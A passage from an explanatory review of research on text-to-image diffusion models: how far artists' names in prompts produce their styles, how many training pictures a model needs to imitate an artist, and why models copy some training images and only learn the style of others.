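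One comparison used CLIP to measure how similar each picture was to the average of the artist's real works. Another used CLIP to compare the picture with a second one made from the same prompt and starting noise, but without the artist's name. A high similarity between these two pictures means that the name made little difference.

| Model | Similarity to the artist's works, simple prompts | Complex prompts | Similarity to the picture without the name, simple prompts | Complex prompts |
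|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.590 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| SDXL | 0.570 | 0.476 | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.522 | 0.441 | 0.632 | 0.816 |

With all three models, complex prompts made the pictures less similar to the artist's work and reduced the effect of the artist's name. The drop in similarity alone would not prove much, because CLIP also responds to subject matter, and a detailed prompt may call for things the artist never painted. The weaker effect of the name is more convincing, because the rest of the prompt stays the same in that comparison.

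Su's team got a similar result in a separate test, where they trained a simple classifier on CSD embeddings to tell whether an SDXL prompt had contained any artist's name. It was right 92.5% of the time for simple prompts and 70.2% for complex ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many complex prompts also ask for other styles, with phrases such as "realistic 3d render", and these compete with the artist's name. That competition, rather than length itself, may be why the imitation is weaker. A long prompt that describes wheat fields and thick paint might well strengthen an imitation of Van Gogh.

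In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found that 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named more than one. With simple prompts on SDXL, each added name changed the picture less than the one before. The picture made with one name had a similarity of 0.571 to the original. The two-name picture had a similarity of 0.711 to the one-name picture, and the three-name picture had a similarity of 0.782 to the two-name picture.

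When a prompt names two artists, the picture usually looks more like the work of the one the model imitates better. Somepalli's team found this in most pairings of five artists, who were, from highest style score to lowest, Carne Griffiths, Roy Lichtenstein, Klimt, Picasso and Ivan Bilibin. The exception was Picasso, whose cubism was more visible than Klimt's style although Klimt scored slightly higher. Reversing the order of the names generally made no difference.

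The team call these findings preliminary. They made the two-name pictures with SDXL Turbo but took the scores from their survey of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the ranking may not be quite right for SDXL Turbo. They suspect that some styles dominate because they are more common in the training data.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The three models in the 372-artist survey date from 2022. Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues warn in a poster about the survey, *Rethinking Artistic Copyright in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that the 20% figure may change as models and prompts improve.

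Newer models do not always imitate named artists more often. Su's team wanted to include Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX in their collection but left them out because an artist's name often had little or no effect on the picture, even in a simple prompt. The team suggests that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that these models may still produce a style if the user describes it in words.

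Frochte measured this for FLUX.1-dev by generating 66 pictures for each of 15 artists. The prompts gave the artist's name, movement and technique along with a neutral subject, and CSD ranked 89 artists by how similar their works were to each picture. Georges de La Tour ranked first for 48% of the pictures prompted with his name, and the Japanese printmaker Sharaku for 26% of his. Hokusai never ranked first but was among the top five for 24% of his. Van Gogh, Monet and Klimt each ranked first for less than 3% of theirs. Frochte points out that a low figure can mean that the model hasn't learned the name or that CSD can't distinguish the artist from others.

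The second problem is the main one in Frochte's test of four newer models, Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2. This time the prompts named the artist and described one of the artist's real works. For four artists whom CSD distinguishes well, it ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 pictures. For four whom it distinguishes badly, it did so for only 1 of 92, but it does almost as badly on their real works. CSD attributed 19 of the 24 pictures prompted with Levitan's name to Shishkin, which doesn't show whether they imitate Levitan well or poorly.

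Even the figure of 88 of 95 overstates how much the artists' names contribute. Frochte repeated the prompts for the Dutch portraitist Frans Hals on three of the models without mentioning him. CSD still ranked Hals first for 10 of 18 pictures, compared with 16 of 18 when the prompts included his name. In those 10 cases, describing a Hals painting was apparently enough to produce something like one.

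The same effect may explain an apparent conflict over Stable Diffusion 3.5. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and the lesser-known F-Lite to imitate 128 painters. Each prompt named the painter, asked for a close resemblance but not an exact copy, and described a real painting. They then showed the images to six AI models that can analyse pictures and asked whether each image was a real painting by that painter, or by another painter chosen at random.

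With Stable Diffusion 3.5, most of these judges accepted the intended painter's name much more often than the random one. With the other two generators, they rejected most pictures under either name. So Stable Diffusion 3.5 can produce recognisable imitations, even though Su's team found that artists' names often don't affect its pictures. The detailed descriptions in Fu's prompts may account for most of the resemblance.

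The judges were not very reliable. When Fu and colleagues tested them on real paintings, GPT-4.1 mini rarely accepted any painter's name, while Pixtral-12B accepted most names, right or wrong. The question's wording is also a problem, because a judge that recognises a picture as AI-generated should answer no even if the style matches perfectly. The team suggest that images from FLUX and F-Lite are easy to tell from human work, which would lead to these rejections.

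A famous artist's name still visibly affects the images that recent models produce. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX, Qwen, LongCat and Hunyuan 1,000 neutral scene descriptions per artist, adding the name of Van Gogh or the Chinese painter Qi Baishi. Three volunteers checked each picture for familiar features that were not in the prompt, and a feature counted if at least two saw it.

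| Unrequested feature | Approximate share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Van Gogh: swirling sky as in *The Starry Night* | 55% |
| Van Gogh: strong blues and yellows, whatever the scene | 52% |
| Van Gogh: thick paint throughout, whatever the period | 26% |
| Van Gogh: added cypresses | 17% |
| Qi Baishi: generic ink-painting background | 45% |
| Qi Baishi: added calligraphy | 23% |
| Qi Baishi: generic Chinese decorative illustration in place of his ink wash | 12% |

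These results are compatible with Van Gogh's low score in Frochte's test of FLUX.1-dev. A subway platform under a swirling blue sky reminds almost anyone of Van Gogh, but most of his paintings don't have a sky like that, so the picture may still differ greatly from his work as a whole. The percentages also combine four models, and FLUX may have added the sky less often than the others.

Xing and colleagues treat the unrequested features as failures of imitation because the models reuse a few famous features instead of adapting the artist's style to the scene. Some of these features are also hard to classify as either style or copying. Thick paint is part of Van Gogh's style, but the swirling sky comes largely from one painting. The team recorded whether a sky looked like the one in *The Starry Night*, but not whether it was close enough to the original to be a partial copy.

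## How many of an artist's pictures must a model see before it can imitate the style?

The best available estimate is that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed roughly 200 to 330 of an artist's pictures to imitate the style. The models tended to imitate artists with more pictures than that in the training data and to miss the styles of artists with fewer. The estimate comes from comparing different artists, and it could easily be off by a hundred pictures or more. It also applies only to general training, where an artist's pictures are scattered among billions of others. Teaching a model one particular style takes far fewer. In one experiment, 9 to 50 paintings per artist were enough, even though the model had previously learned almost entirely from photographs.

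### Comparing artists instead of retraining models

Verma and colleagues call this number the imitation threshold. In principle, an experiment could measure it for a single artist:

imitation threshold = smallest k at which a model trained on k of the artist's pictures produces recognisable imitations

To find how many pictures a model needs to imitate Piet Mondrian, researchers would remove all of his pictures from the training data, put back k of them, train a model from scratch and test whether it could imitate him. They would repeat this with other values of k, and if they halved the range each time, they would need about 17 models to search 100,000 possible values. Training one such model cost about $600,000, so Verma and colleagues estimate that the experiment would cost about $10 million for one artist.

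Instead, they used models that had already been trained and compared artists with different numbers of pictures in LAION. The abstract painter Robert Goodnough had 57, the Korean painter Park Seo-Bo had 127, Mondrian had about 11,000 and Van Gogh about 213,000. The comparison works only if a model trained on 11,000 of Goodnough's pictures would imitate him as well as it imitates Mondrian.

The team chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists from WikiArt. To count an artist's pictures, they searched LAION's captions for the name and used CLIP to discard anything that wasn't art. They then used CSD to compare the remaining pictures with up to ten genuine works by the artist, and kept those that resembled at least one. Next, they generated 1,000 pictures in each artist's style. The artist's imitation score is the average CSD similarity between these pictures and the ten training pictures most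 like them.

Finally, they sorted the artists by count and used a program to look for the first jump in the scores. The program divides the sorted list into stretches and adds up the squared distance of each score from its stretch's average. Each extra division adds a penalty, so the program makes one only where it lowers the sum by more than the penalty. Suppose six artists with 20, 90, 150, 320, 700 and 2,000 pictures score 0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.46. The sum is 0.094 with no division and 0.0004 with a division after the third artist, so the threshold lies between 150 and 320 pictures.

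### The first figures and the revised ones

Verma, Rassin and colleagues published their first results in 2024. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025) revised them and added an older diffusion model, trained on a LAION collection of 400 million image-text pairs.

| Model | Classical artists, 2024 | Classical artists, 2025 | Modern artists, 2024 | Modern artists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 112 | 304 | 198 | 208 |
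| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 112 | 302 | 198 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 330 | 241 | 292 |
| Older diffusion model | – | 416 | – | 412 |

For classical artists, the threshold in versions 1.1 and 1.5 nearly tripled. One difference is that the 2024 figures come from a single run on each whole set of artists, while the 2025 figures are averages over 1,000 random subsets. In the single run for version 1.1, the program found two jumps among the classical artists, at 112 and 391 pictures, and the team reported the first. The new average falls between the two. Perhaps the scores rise throughout the range from about 100 to 400 pictures, with no single obvious step.

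The 2025 paper gives the classical threshold for version 1.1 as 304 ± 2 in one place and 304 ± 56 in another. The two are consistent if 56 is the typical variation between subsets, because the uncertainty of an average over 1,000 subsets is then 56/√1000, or about 2. The larger number is more useful because it shows how much the result depends on which artists are in the sample.

Both papers also give an overall range, 200 to 600 pictures in 2024 and 200 to 700 in 2025. These ranges include thresholds for imitating people's faces, which go up to 626 in the revised results. The revised thresholds for styles alone run from 208 to 416. The 2024 range did not fit that paper's results, because most of its style thresholds were below 200.

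PetaPixel's *AI Can Reproduce Popular Artworks When Trained on Just 200 Images* (2024) repeats the old figures, reporting that capturing Van Gogh's brushstrokes may require as few as 112 images. But the method gives one threshold for a whole group of artists, and Verma and colleagues state that it cannot give one for Van Gogh alone. He also wasn't in the group with the threshold of 112, because the team had classed him as modern. The headline describes imitating a style as reproducing artworks, and it omits the billions of other pictures that the models trained on.

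### Is there a jump at all?

To check their method, Verma's team ran something close to the ideal experiment, but with faces instead of art. They picked ten politicians who had become well known only after the release of the training data. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 50 to 800 pictures of each one, mixed with random LAION pictures to make 10,000 in total, and used every picture once. The average imitation scores were:

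| Pictures of the politician | Imitation score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | – |
| 100 | 0.16 | +0.09 |
| 150 | 0.19 | +0.03 |
| 200 | 0.21 | +0.02 |
| 250 | 0.26 | +0.05 |
| 300 | 0.27 | +0.01 |
| 400 | 0.29 | +0.02 |
| 500 | 0.31 | +0.02 |
| 600 | 0.32 | +0.01 |
| 700 | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| 800 | 0.34 | −0.02 |

The team counted a face as imitated once the score reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the ordinary experiment. That took 250 pictures, close to their 2024 estimate of 234, and they concluded that the method is accurate. However, the revised estimates for politicians, 284 in version 1.1 and 302 in version 1.5, are further from 250. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off, since 0.20 would have given 200 pictures and 0.30 would have given 500.

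More importantly, the scores climb gradually. The biggest rise is between 50 and 100 pictures, well below the supposed threshold. A program designed to find jumps will still report one between 200 and 250 pictures, although the score rises by only 0.05 there, because splitting the eleven scores at that point reduces the squared distances most, from 0.076 to 0.019.

If models learn styles the way they learn faces, their imitations improve gradually as they see more of an artist's pictures, and the 300-picture threshold is only a convenient cutoff.

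### What the method takes for granted

The method assumes that artists with equal counts are equally easy to imitate. To test this, Verma's team took pairs of artists whose counts differed by fewer than ten and averaged the differences in their scores. The averages were −0.009 for classical artists and −0.001 for modern ones, which the team took as support for the assumption. But positive and negative differences cancel out in such an average, so it would be zero even if half the pairs differed by 0.3 in one direction and half by 0.3 in the other.

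There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Antoine Blanchard painted Paris streets over and over, while 300 Picassos would be spread over several styles. The team's own results for faces also cast doubt on it, since all the models needed more pictures of celebrities than of politicians. The team attributes this difference to the politicians having about twice as many pictures in which they appear alone.

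That explanation also conflicts with the assumption that every picture contributes equally. The clearest counterexample is the television personality Cacee Cobb, whom Stable Diffusion imitates badly although she appears in 706 training pictures. She is alone in only six of them. For an artist, the equivalent of a group picture might be a photograph of a gallery wall. Repeats also matter, because the method counts pictures rather than works. A count of 300 could mean 300 different canvases or one canvas repeated 300 times, which would mostly teach the model that one canvas.

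Verma's team tested this assumption by fine-tuning on 20 random samples of 400 pictures for each of five politicians. The scores for each politician hardly varied between samples. One would expect this even if some pictures were far more useful than others, because each sample of 400 would contain its share of the useful ones.

The last assumption is that nothing else linked to an artist's count affects the score, but fame could. An artist with many pictures in LAION probably also had many in the data that OpenAI used to train CLIP, whose text encoder guides the version 1 models. CSD learned from artists' names that were popular in prompts, so it may recognise famous styles better. The politician test avoids the problem with CLIP, which can have learned little about people who weren't yet well known, but it can't rule out either problem for art.

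The way the score is calculated also raises it for artists with many pictures, because it uses only the ten training pictures most similar to the outputs. As an invented example, suppose the model has learned nothing about an artist, and the similarities between the training pictures and the outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If the artist has 10 pictures, the top ten are all of them, and the score is about 0.20. With 100 pictures, the score would be about 0.38, and with 1,000 about 0.47. The real effect may be much smaller, but it would raise scores over the same range of picture counts in which the threshold lies.

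### Mossa and other miscounted artists

Some artists score far higher than their picture counts would suggest. Stable Diffusion imitates the French Symbolist Gustav Adolf Mossa well, though LAION has only 19 pictures under his full name. When Verma's team searched for "Mossa" alone, they counted 15,850. They found the same pattern with Nicolas Toussaint Charlet, whose count rose from 78 to 533 when they left out his surname, and Wilhelm von Kaulbach, whose count rose from 81 to 978 when they left out his first name.

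Different names for the same artist are surely part of the explanation, but the new count of 15,850 pictures for Mossa is hard to believe, because it is higher than Édouard Manet's 14,620. Many of those pictures are probably not Mossa's work. The explanation is also a little too easy to apply, because almost any artist who seems to break the rule will have a shorter name that appears in more captions.

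Dead links are another source of undercounting. The team could not retrieve about 26% of the pictures they looked for because of them, but more of the links presumably worked when the developers trained the models. If the missing pictures were like the rest, the thresholds for version 1.1 would rise from 304 to about 411 pictures for classical artists and from 208 to about 281 for modern ones.

The style results had only a small human check. One art expert rated five generated pictures for each of 20 artists, with ten artists below the threshold and ten above. The ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the CSD scores and agreed with the threshold for 19 of the 20 artists.

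The 2024 paper reports the same results for this check, although its threshold for classical artists was 112 pictures. If the expert rated the same 20 classical artists both times, with ten on each side of the threshold, none of them can have had between 112 and 304 pictures, so the check can't show which threshold is more accurate. The check still supports the broader finding that the models imitate artists with very few pictures badly and artists with thousands of pictures well.

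### A model that learned from photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data containing almost no art, then tested how few paintings it needed to learn a style.

The researchers started with a collection of photographs and removed any whose caption mentioned art or that CLIP scored as similar to words such as "painting". This left 9.11 million pictures. They trained the denoiser and the autoencoder from scratch. They used BERT, a network trained only on text, instead of CLIP's text encoder, which may have learned about art from pictures.

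Some art got through the filtering. One of the researchers looked at 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found 71 that contained art, compared with 315 in a sample from before the filtering. Over half of the 71 showed sculptures, and most of the others showed logos or installations. Three showed drawings and none showed paintings. At that rate, the whole collection would have about 65,000 pictures containing art, including roughly 2,700 with drawings. It could also easily contain one or two thousand pictures of paintings, since a sample of 10,000 could miss them all. This is still far less art than in the data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the team estimate that about a third of the pictures contain some.

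They then fine-tuned the model separately for each of 17 artists from WikiArt, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, or about 22 on average. They chose each set by hand so that its colours, brushwork and subjects were consistent. The fine-tuning method, called LoRA, leaves the model's weights as they are and trains a small number of extra ones. Each painting had a caption that described its subject and ended with "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is a meaningless word that stands for the artist. The training program minimised

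loss = ‖estimate with the phrase − true noise‖² + 50 × ‖estimate without the phrase − original model's estimate‖²

The first part is the usual training goal. The second part penalises any change the extra weights make to the model's estimates when the phrase is missing, which ties the style to the phrase. In a test where the model repainted existing pictures, leaving out the second part cut the average CSD score from 0.29 to 0.14.

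When the models made new pictures from prompts, the average scores were:

| Model and method | CSD similarity to the artist's works |
|---|---|
| Photograph model, fine-tuned on the artist | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, artist's name in the prompt | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, StyleAligned | 0.47 |
| Photograph model, StyleAligned | 0.22 |

StyleAligned transfers the look of a reference picture without extra training, so it relies on what the model already knows. It worked much better with Stable Diffusion than with the photograph model, as one would expect if the photograph model knew little about art before fine-tuning.

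A score of 0.34 is below the suggested CSD cut-off of 0.5, but it is a plain average over the artist's works, and Levitan's own paintings have a median similarity of only 0.29 to one another. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the score itself.

Ren's team also showed online workers three works by an artist and asked which of two other pictures matched the style better. They kept the answers of 42 workers who passed a reliability check. These workers preferred the fine-tuned photograph model to Stable Diffusion with the artist's name 76.2% of the time, but preferred it to Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned only 31.5% of the time. They usually chose real paintings over either model's pictures, picking the photograph model's 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1%.

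The fairest comparison is with Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the same kind of fine-tuning on the same paintings. The workers rated the two models' repaintings of existing pictures about equally. All the art in Stable Diffusion's general training seems to have given it little advantage.

Ren and colleagues tested whether the leftover art could explain the photograph model's success with Van Gogh's style. They used textual inversion, a method that leaves the model unchanged and searches for an embedding that makes it produce a given style. The search succeeded with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed with the photograph model, so that model apparently had not already learned his style. The test covered only one artist, but the weak StyleAligned result for all 17 is consistent with it.

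The team also used a program that estimates which training pictures influenced an output most. For an imitation of Picasso, the five pictures ranked highest were all paintings from the fine-tuning set. For imitations of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the highest-ranked pictures were photographs. The team suggest that photographs already contain some of the foundations of visual style. They may be right, but the program is only approximate, and with 9 million photographs and at most 50 paintings to compare, some photographs were bound to resemble the output.

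The team also fine-tuned the model on 11 works by the artist Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He found the compositions weak but recognised his own way of shading landscapes and shapes. He said that people who knew his work would recognise it too, and would contact him if the pictures appeared online.

### Why 22 paintings can be enough

Fine-tuning uses each picture many times, so Ren's result doesn't necessarily contradict a threshold of 200 to 330 pictures. Ren's team ran 1,000 training steps with five paintings at a time, so each of the 22 paintings was used about 230 times. In the politician test, Verma's team reached their cut-off with 250 pictures used once each. Ren's training therefore involved about 20 times as many uses (5,000 compared with 250), with about a tenth as many pictures.

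Fine-tuning is also an easier task. In general training, the model has to learn thousands of artists' names from messy captions, and most of the pictures it trains on between one Mossa painting and the next have nothing to do with him. Fine-tuning involves one style, one invented word and a set of paintings chosen for their similarity. This is why Verma and colleagues limit their threshold to general training.

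An illustrator with 200 pictures online is at the lower end of the estimates of how many a general model needs, so it may or may not be able to imitate her when a user types her name. But anyone who wants to fine-tune a model on her work has plenty of pictures, about nine times as many as Ren's team used for a typical artist.

### The disappearance of Greg Rutkowski

Whether an artist's name works in a prompt depends on more than how many of the artist's pictures the model has seen. Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working with Stable Diffusion 2. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) quotes one user who asked, "What did you do to Greg."

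Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, blamed the new text encoder, OpenCLIP. He told The Verge, "There has been no specific filtering of artists here."

The company also made its filter against sexual content stricter, which might have removed some fantasy art by accident, so this is not a clean natural experiment on the encoder. The two explanations also overlap. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* points out that OpenCLIP was itself trained on a subset of LAION. If the encoder handles Rutkowski's name badly, that may be because it was trained on few of his pictures.

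The users' complaints are also weak evidence about Rutkowski's style. Willison (2022), a software developer, describes using his name as a trick for getting high-quality fantasy art. Many people who typed it may have wanted a polished picture and cared little whether it resembled Rutkowski's work.

The style scores from Somepalli's team are better evidence. By that measure, version 2.1 still imitated Rutkowski poorly, unlike version 1.4. Version 2.1 kept the new encoder but loosened the filter, so his style should have at least partly returned if the strict filter had been the main cause. This favours Mostaque's explanation, although the two versions were still trained on different sets of pictures.

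Verma's team also blame the encoder for the higher thresholds in version 2.1. They point out that the 2024 thresholds for politicians were nearly the same in all five version 1 models, at 234 to 252 pictures, but rose to 369 in version 2.1. However, the version 1 models shared both their encoder and their training data, so this comparison also can't show which of the two caused the rise.

Between versions 1.1 and 2.1, the revised threshold rose by about 40% for modern artists and 9% for classical ones. If Rutkowski had only a few hundred pictures in LAION, an increase of that size could be enough to stop the model from imitating his style, but if he had thousands, the change between versions must have affected his name much more than most.

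A clean test would be to train two models on the same pictures with different encoders, but that would take a lot of compute. Textual inversion, which searches for an embedding that reproduces a given style, takes less. If it found an embedding that made Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitate Rutkowski, that would show the model could still produce his style and had only lost the connection to his name. It would not prove that his pictures were in the training data, since the model might have learned the elements of his style from other fantasy artists.

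## Why does the same model copy some pictures and only learn the style of others?

The training goal by itself favours copying, because a denoiser with the lowest possible error on its training pictures could only reproduce them. Diffusion models can produce new pictures because real networks don reach that minimum, though they get closer to it for some pictures than for others. A network can learn what many different pictures share, such as an artist's brushwork, without learning to reproduce any one of them. But if one picture keeps recurring in the training data, or is the only one that fits its caption, the network can get close enough to the minimum to reproduce it. Researchers have tested the causes of copying fairly directly, but the explanation of style rests mostly on experiments with small photographs of faces and objects, so applying it to art is an inference.

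### A perfect denoiser can only copy

The argument is easiest to follow if the training program simply adds noise to the picture:

noisy picture = picture + σ × random noise

Here σ is the noise level. (Dividing the usual training blend by √a gives the same thing.) Subtracting the estimated noise from the noisy picture gives an estimate of the clean picture.

A noisy picture x could have come from any training picture, but the nearest ones are the most likely sources. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is therefore an average of all the training pictures in which the likelier ones count for more. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write it as

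best estimate = w₁ × picture 1 + w₂ × picture 2 + …

wᵢ = exp(−distance(x, picture i)² / 2σ²) / (sum of the same expression over all training pictures)

Take the smallest possible example, a training set of two one-pixel pictures, black at −1 and white at +1. The formula then simplifies to

best estimate = tanh(x / σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Suppose the noisy pixel is at 0.2, slightly nearer white. At σ = 2, the best estimate is tanh(0.05), or about 0.05, which is a middling grey. Either picture could easily have ended up there. At σ = 0.2, it is tanh(5), or almost exactly 1. A white pixel would have had to move by four times the noise level to reach 0.2, but a black one by six times, which is far less likely.

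Each step of generation lowers σ and moves the pixel part of the way towards the current estimate. The final picture is the last estimate, which at low noise is nearly always black or white. The same happens with millions of full-size pictures, because at low noise a single training picture has almost all the weight. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback. As the noisy picture gets closer to a training picture, the training picture gains weight, and the next step pulls the noisy picture harder towards it.

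### How an imperfect network stops short

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, imitate a real network by giving the perfect denoiser an error of size δ, as if each training picture were a small cloud instead of a point:

imperfect estimate = (δ² × x + σ² × best estimate at noise level √(σ² + δ²)) / (σ² + δ²)

The error makes the denoiser work as if there were more noise than there is, so it is slower to settle on one training picture. The error also makes the denoiser mix x, the noisy picture itself, into its output. Once σ is much smaller than δ, x dominates and the denoiser leaves the picture almost unchanged.

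With δ = 0.5, the estimate for x = 0.2 at σ = 0.2 is 0.25 instead of 1. The table follows both denoisers through a complete run of four steps from the same starting pixel. After each step,

new pixel = estimate + (new σ / old σ) × (old pixel − estimate)

| Noise level σ | Perfect: pixel | Perfect: estimate | Imperfect: pixel | Imperfect: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
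| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The perfect denoiser returns the white training picture. The imperfect one returns a grey of 0.20, which is in neither training picture.

Whether that grey is a good new picture depends on what lies between the training pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann place their training pictures around a circle, where the points in between are just as valid, so the error helps to fill the gaps. But the points between real pictures are often not valid pictures. A random error would mostly add grain to a training picture, which could not turn *The Starry Night* into a picture of a dog on a kitchen chair. To produce sensible new pictures, a network has to make errors that are more structured than random noise.

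### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli propose one explanation for that order. They study convolutional networks, which process each part of a picture using the pixels around it and apply the same weights everywhere. Such a network can only match a noisy picture to the training pictures in small patches, and each patch can match one from any position in any training picture. The best estimate is still a weighted average, but of patches rather than whole pictures, so different parts of the output can come from different sources. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together.

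The simplest example has one all-black and one all-white training picture, each with many pixels. A perfect denoiser could produce only those two pictures. A denoiser that works with patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. These patterns include black and white stripes two pixels wide and many arrangements of blobs.

Kamb and Ganguli then compared their formula with networks trained on four collections of small pictures: digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. Given the same starting noise, the formula predicted the individual outputs of the best-matched network on each collection with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. It also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of generation, the networks use patches less than about five pixels wide,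 so distant parts of a garment can turn into legs independently.

This might also apply to style, since brushwork is visible in small patches and a network could combine Van Gogh's strokes without repeating the layout of any painting. But the experiments involved no art or written prompts, and Stable Diffusion also has attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. When Kamb and Ganguli tested a network with attention on the everyday objects, the median r² was 0.77, well below the other results but better than the 0.48 for a perfect denoiser. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic.

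### How a name becomes attached to a style

Kaiser and Kollmann point out that, given a prompt, the perfect denoiser averages only the training pictures that match it. If the prompt is a caption that belongs to one picture, the average is just that picture, whereas about 213,000 pictures match the name "Van Gogh".

Suppose two numbers describe each painting. The first is its colour contrast, which is 0.8 in every painting. The second is the position of a tree, which is −1 (left) in half of them and +1 (right) in the other half. At high noise, all the paintings have similar weights, so the estimate is close to their plain average, (0.8, 0), which keeps the shared contrast but loses the tree's position because left and right cancel out.

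This is a better explanation of how a model could learn an artist's colours than of how it could learn brushwork. Strokes fall in different places on every canvas, so the average of a thousand Van Goghs would be a smooth blur. A model more plausibly learns brushwork through changes to its weights that add up across paintings. As a simplified example, suppose each of 100 different paintings adds 1 to a weight that affects stroke texture, and randomly adds or subtracts 1 from a weight that affects layout. The texture weight moves by 100, but the layout weight typically moves by only about 10 (√100).

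If the 100 pictures are instead all copies of *The Starry Night*, every copy changes the layout weight in the same direction, so both weights move by 100. If training works roughly like this, a repeated picture's layout is another regularity in the data, and the network needs no separate mechanism for copying.

Two findings about art are consistent with this account. Models tend to imitate artists better when the training data include more of their pictures. In Somepalli's style survey, artists with more varied paintings also tended to have styles that carried over better to pictures of dogs, as expected if variety separates the style from the subjects. Both findings are correlations across artists, so they don't test the account directly or show what happened inside the network.

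It is also unclear which parts of the network produce a style. Kumar's team could recognise styles from a diffusion model's internal features, so those features contain information about style, but they may not produce it. A stronger test would be to change the features in one layer and check whether the brushwork disappears while the dog stays on its chair.

### Repeated pictures and one-to-one captions

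Repeating a picture in the training data shifts even the perfect denoiser's estimate towards that picture. In the earlier example of black and white pixels, at σ = 1, a noisy pixel at −1 has exactly the value of the black picture. With one copy of each picture, the best estimate is −0.76, which is fairly dark. With 99 copies of the white picture and one of the black, the best estimate for the same noisy pixel is +0.86, which is close to white.

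Captions matter at least as much in practice. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) first looked at about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical LAION pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced some of these pictures, all from groups whose captions were also alike.

The team then ran controlled experiments by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION pictures. In some runs, they made repeated pictures five times as likely to come up during training. They generated 4,000 pictures from each model, used SSCD to find the training picture closest to each one, and reported the similarity score that the top 5% of outputs exceeded.

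| Training pictures | Captions | Score exceeded by the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | One per picture | 0.638 |
| No repeats | 21 per picture, chosen at random each time | 0.420 |
| Some repeated | Varied between repeats | 0.576 |
| Some repeated | Same caption each time | 0.663 |

Repeating pictures along with their captions raised the score only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.663. Giving each picture many captions made a much bigger difference. But the experiment probably understates the effect of repetition. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 16 pictures per step, so even without deliberate repeats it used each picture about 160 times, as often as a single pass through the data would use a picture with 160 copies.

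In another experiment, the team varied the captions on a collection of photographs of ten kinds of things. The models copied least when every photograph had the caption "An image", and most when a captioning program had described each photograph individually. Captions made of random words led to less copying than the descriptions did, although they were just as specific to one picture. The team compare specific captions to keys that retrieve particular pictures, and such captions apparently work better if they also describe the picture.

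Kaiser and Kollmann found a related effect using class labels instead of written captions. They trained networks on the same small photographs, sorted into different numbers of classes. The more classes there were, the more accurately the networks denoised their training pictures compared with new ones. The difference appeared mainly at higher noise levels, which suggests that the label has most of its effect early in generation. A text prompt is like a label for a class with very few pictures.

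In Stable Diffusion 1.4, short captions have extra influence because of how the text encoder pads them. The encoder always outputs 77 embeddings, including one for a marker at the end of the text. Kim and No explain that this is the only embedding CLIP's makers directly trained to represent the whole caption. The encoder fills any unused places by repeating the end marker, so the denoiser receives a short caption along with dozens of nearly identical summaries of it.

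They tested this on 458 prompts that reliably triggered copies, using SSCD to measure how similar each altered output was to the usual one. Blanking out only the end marker left the similarity at 0.95, because its repeats carried the same information. The similarity was 0.42 when they blanked out the caption's own words and 0.07 when they blanked out the repeats.

So much of the prompt's influence comes from the repeats when the model generates a copy. But the repeats alone can't explain why it memorized these pictures, since most short captions don't trigger copies, even though they all have the same padding. Kim and No nevertheless think the change in padding is the main reason version 2.1 makes so few exact copies, whereas Somepalli's team credit the removal of duplicate pictures. Removing duplicates probably helped, since it also reduced copying in the separate test for Stable Diffusion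 3, but the padding may still have increased copying in version 1.4.

Neither change ended copying. When Somepalli's team ran 100,000 prompts from real users through version 2.1, about 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5 against some training picture, although some of these were false matches between pictures with simple textures. The team also found that fine-tuned models copy simple pictures more than complex ones, but some of that difference may come from the same kind of false match by SSCD.

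### Pictures with few neighbours

A model can also copy some training pictures and not others when there are no repeats and no captions. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain this by how crowded the data are around each picture. In plain terms, their theory depends on

expected neighbours = number of training pictures × chance that a picture falls within a set distance

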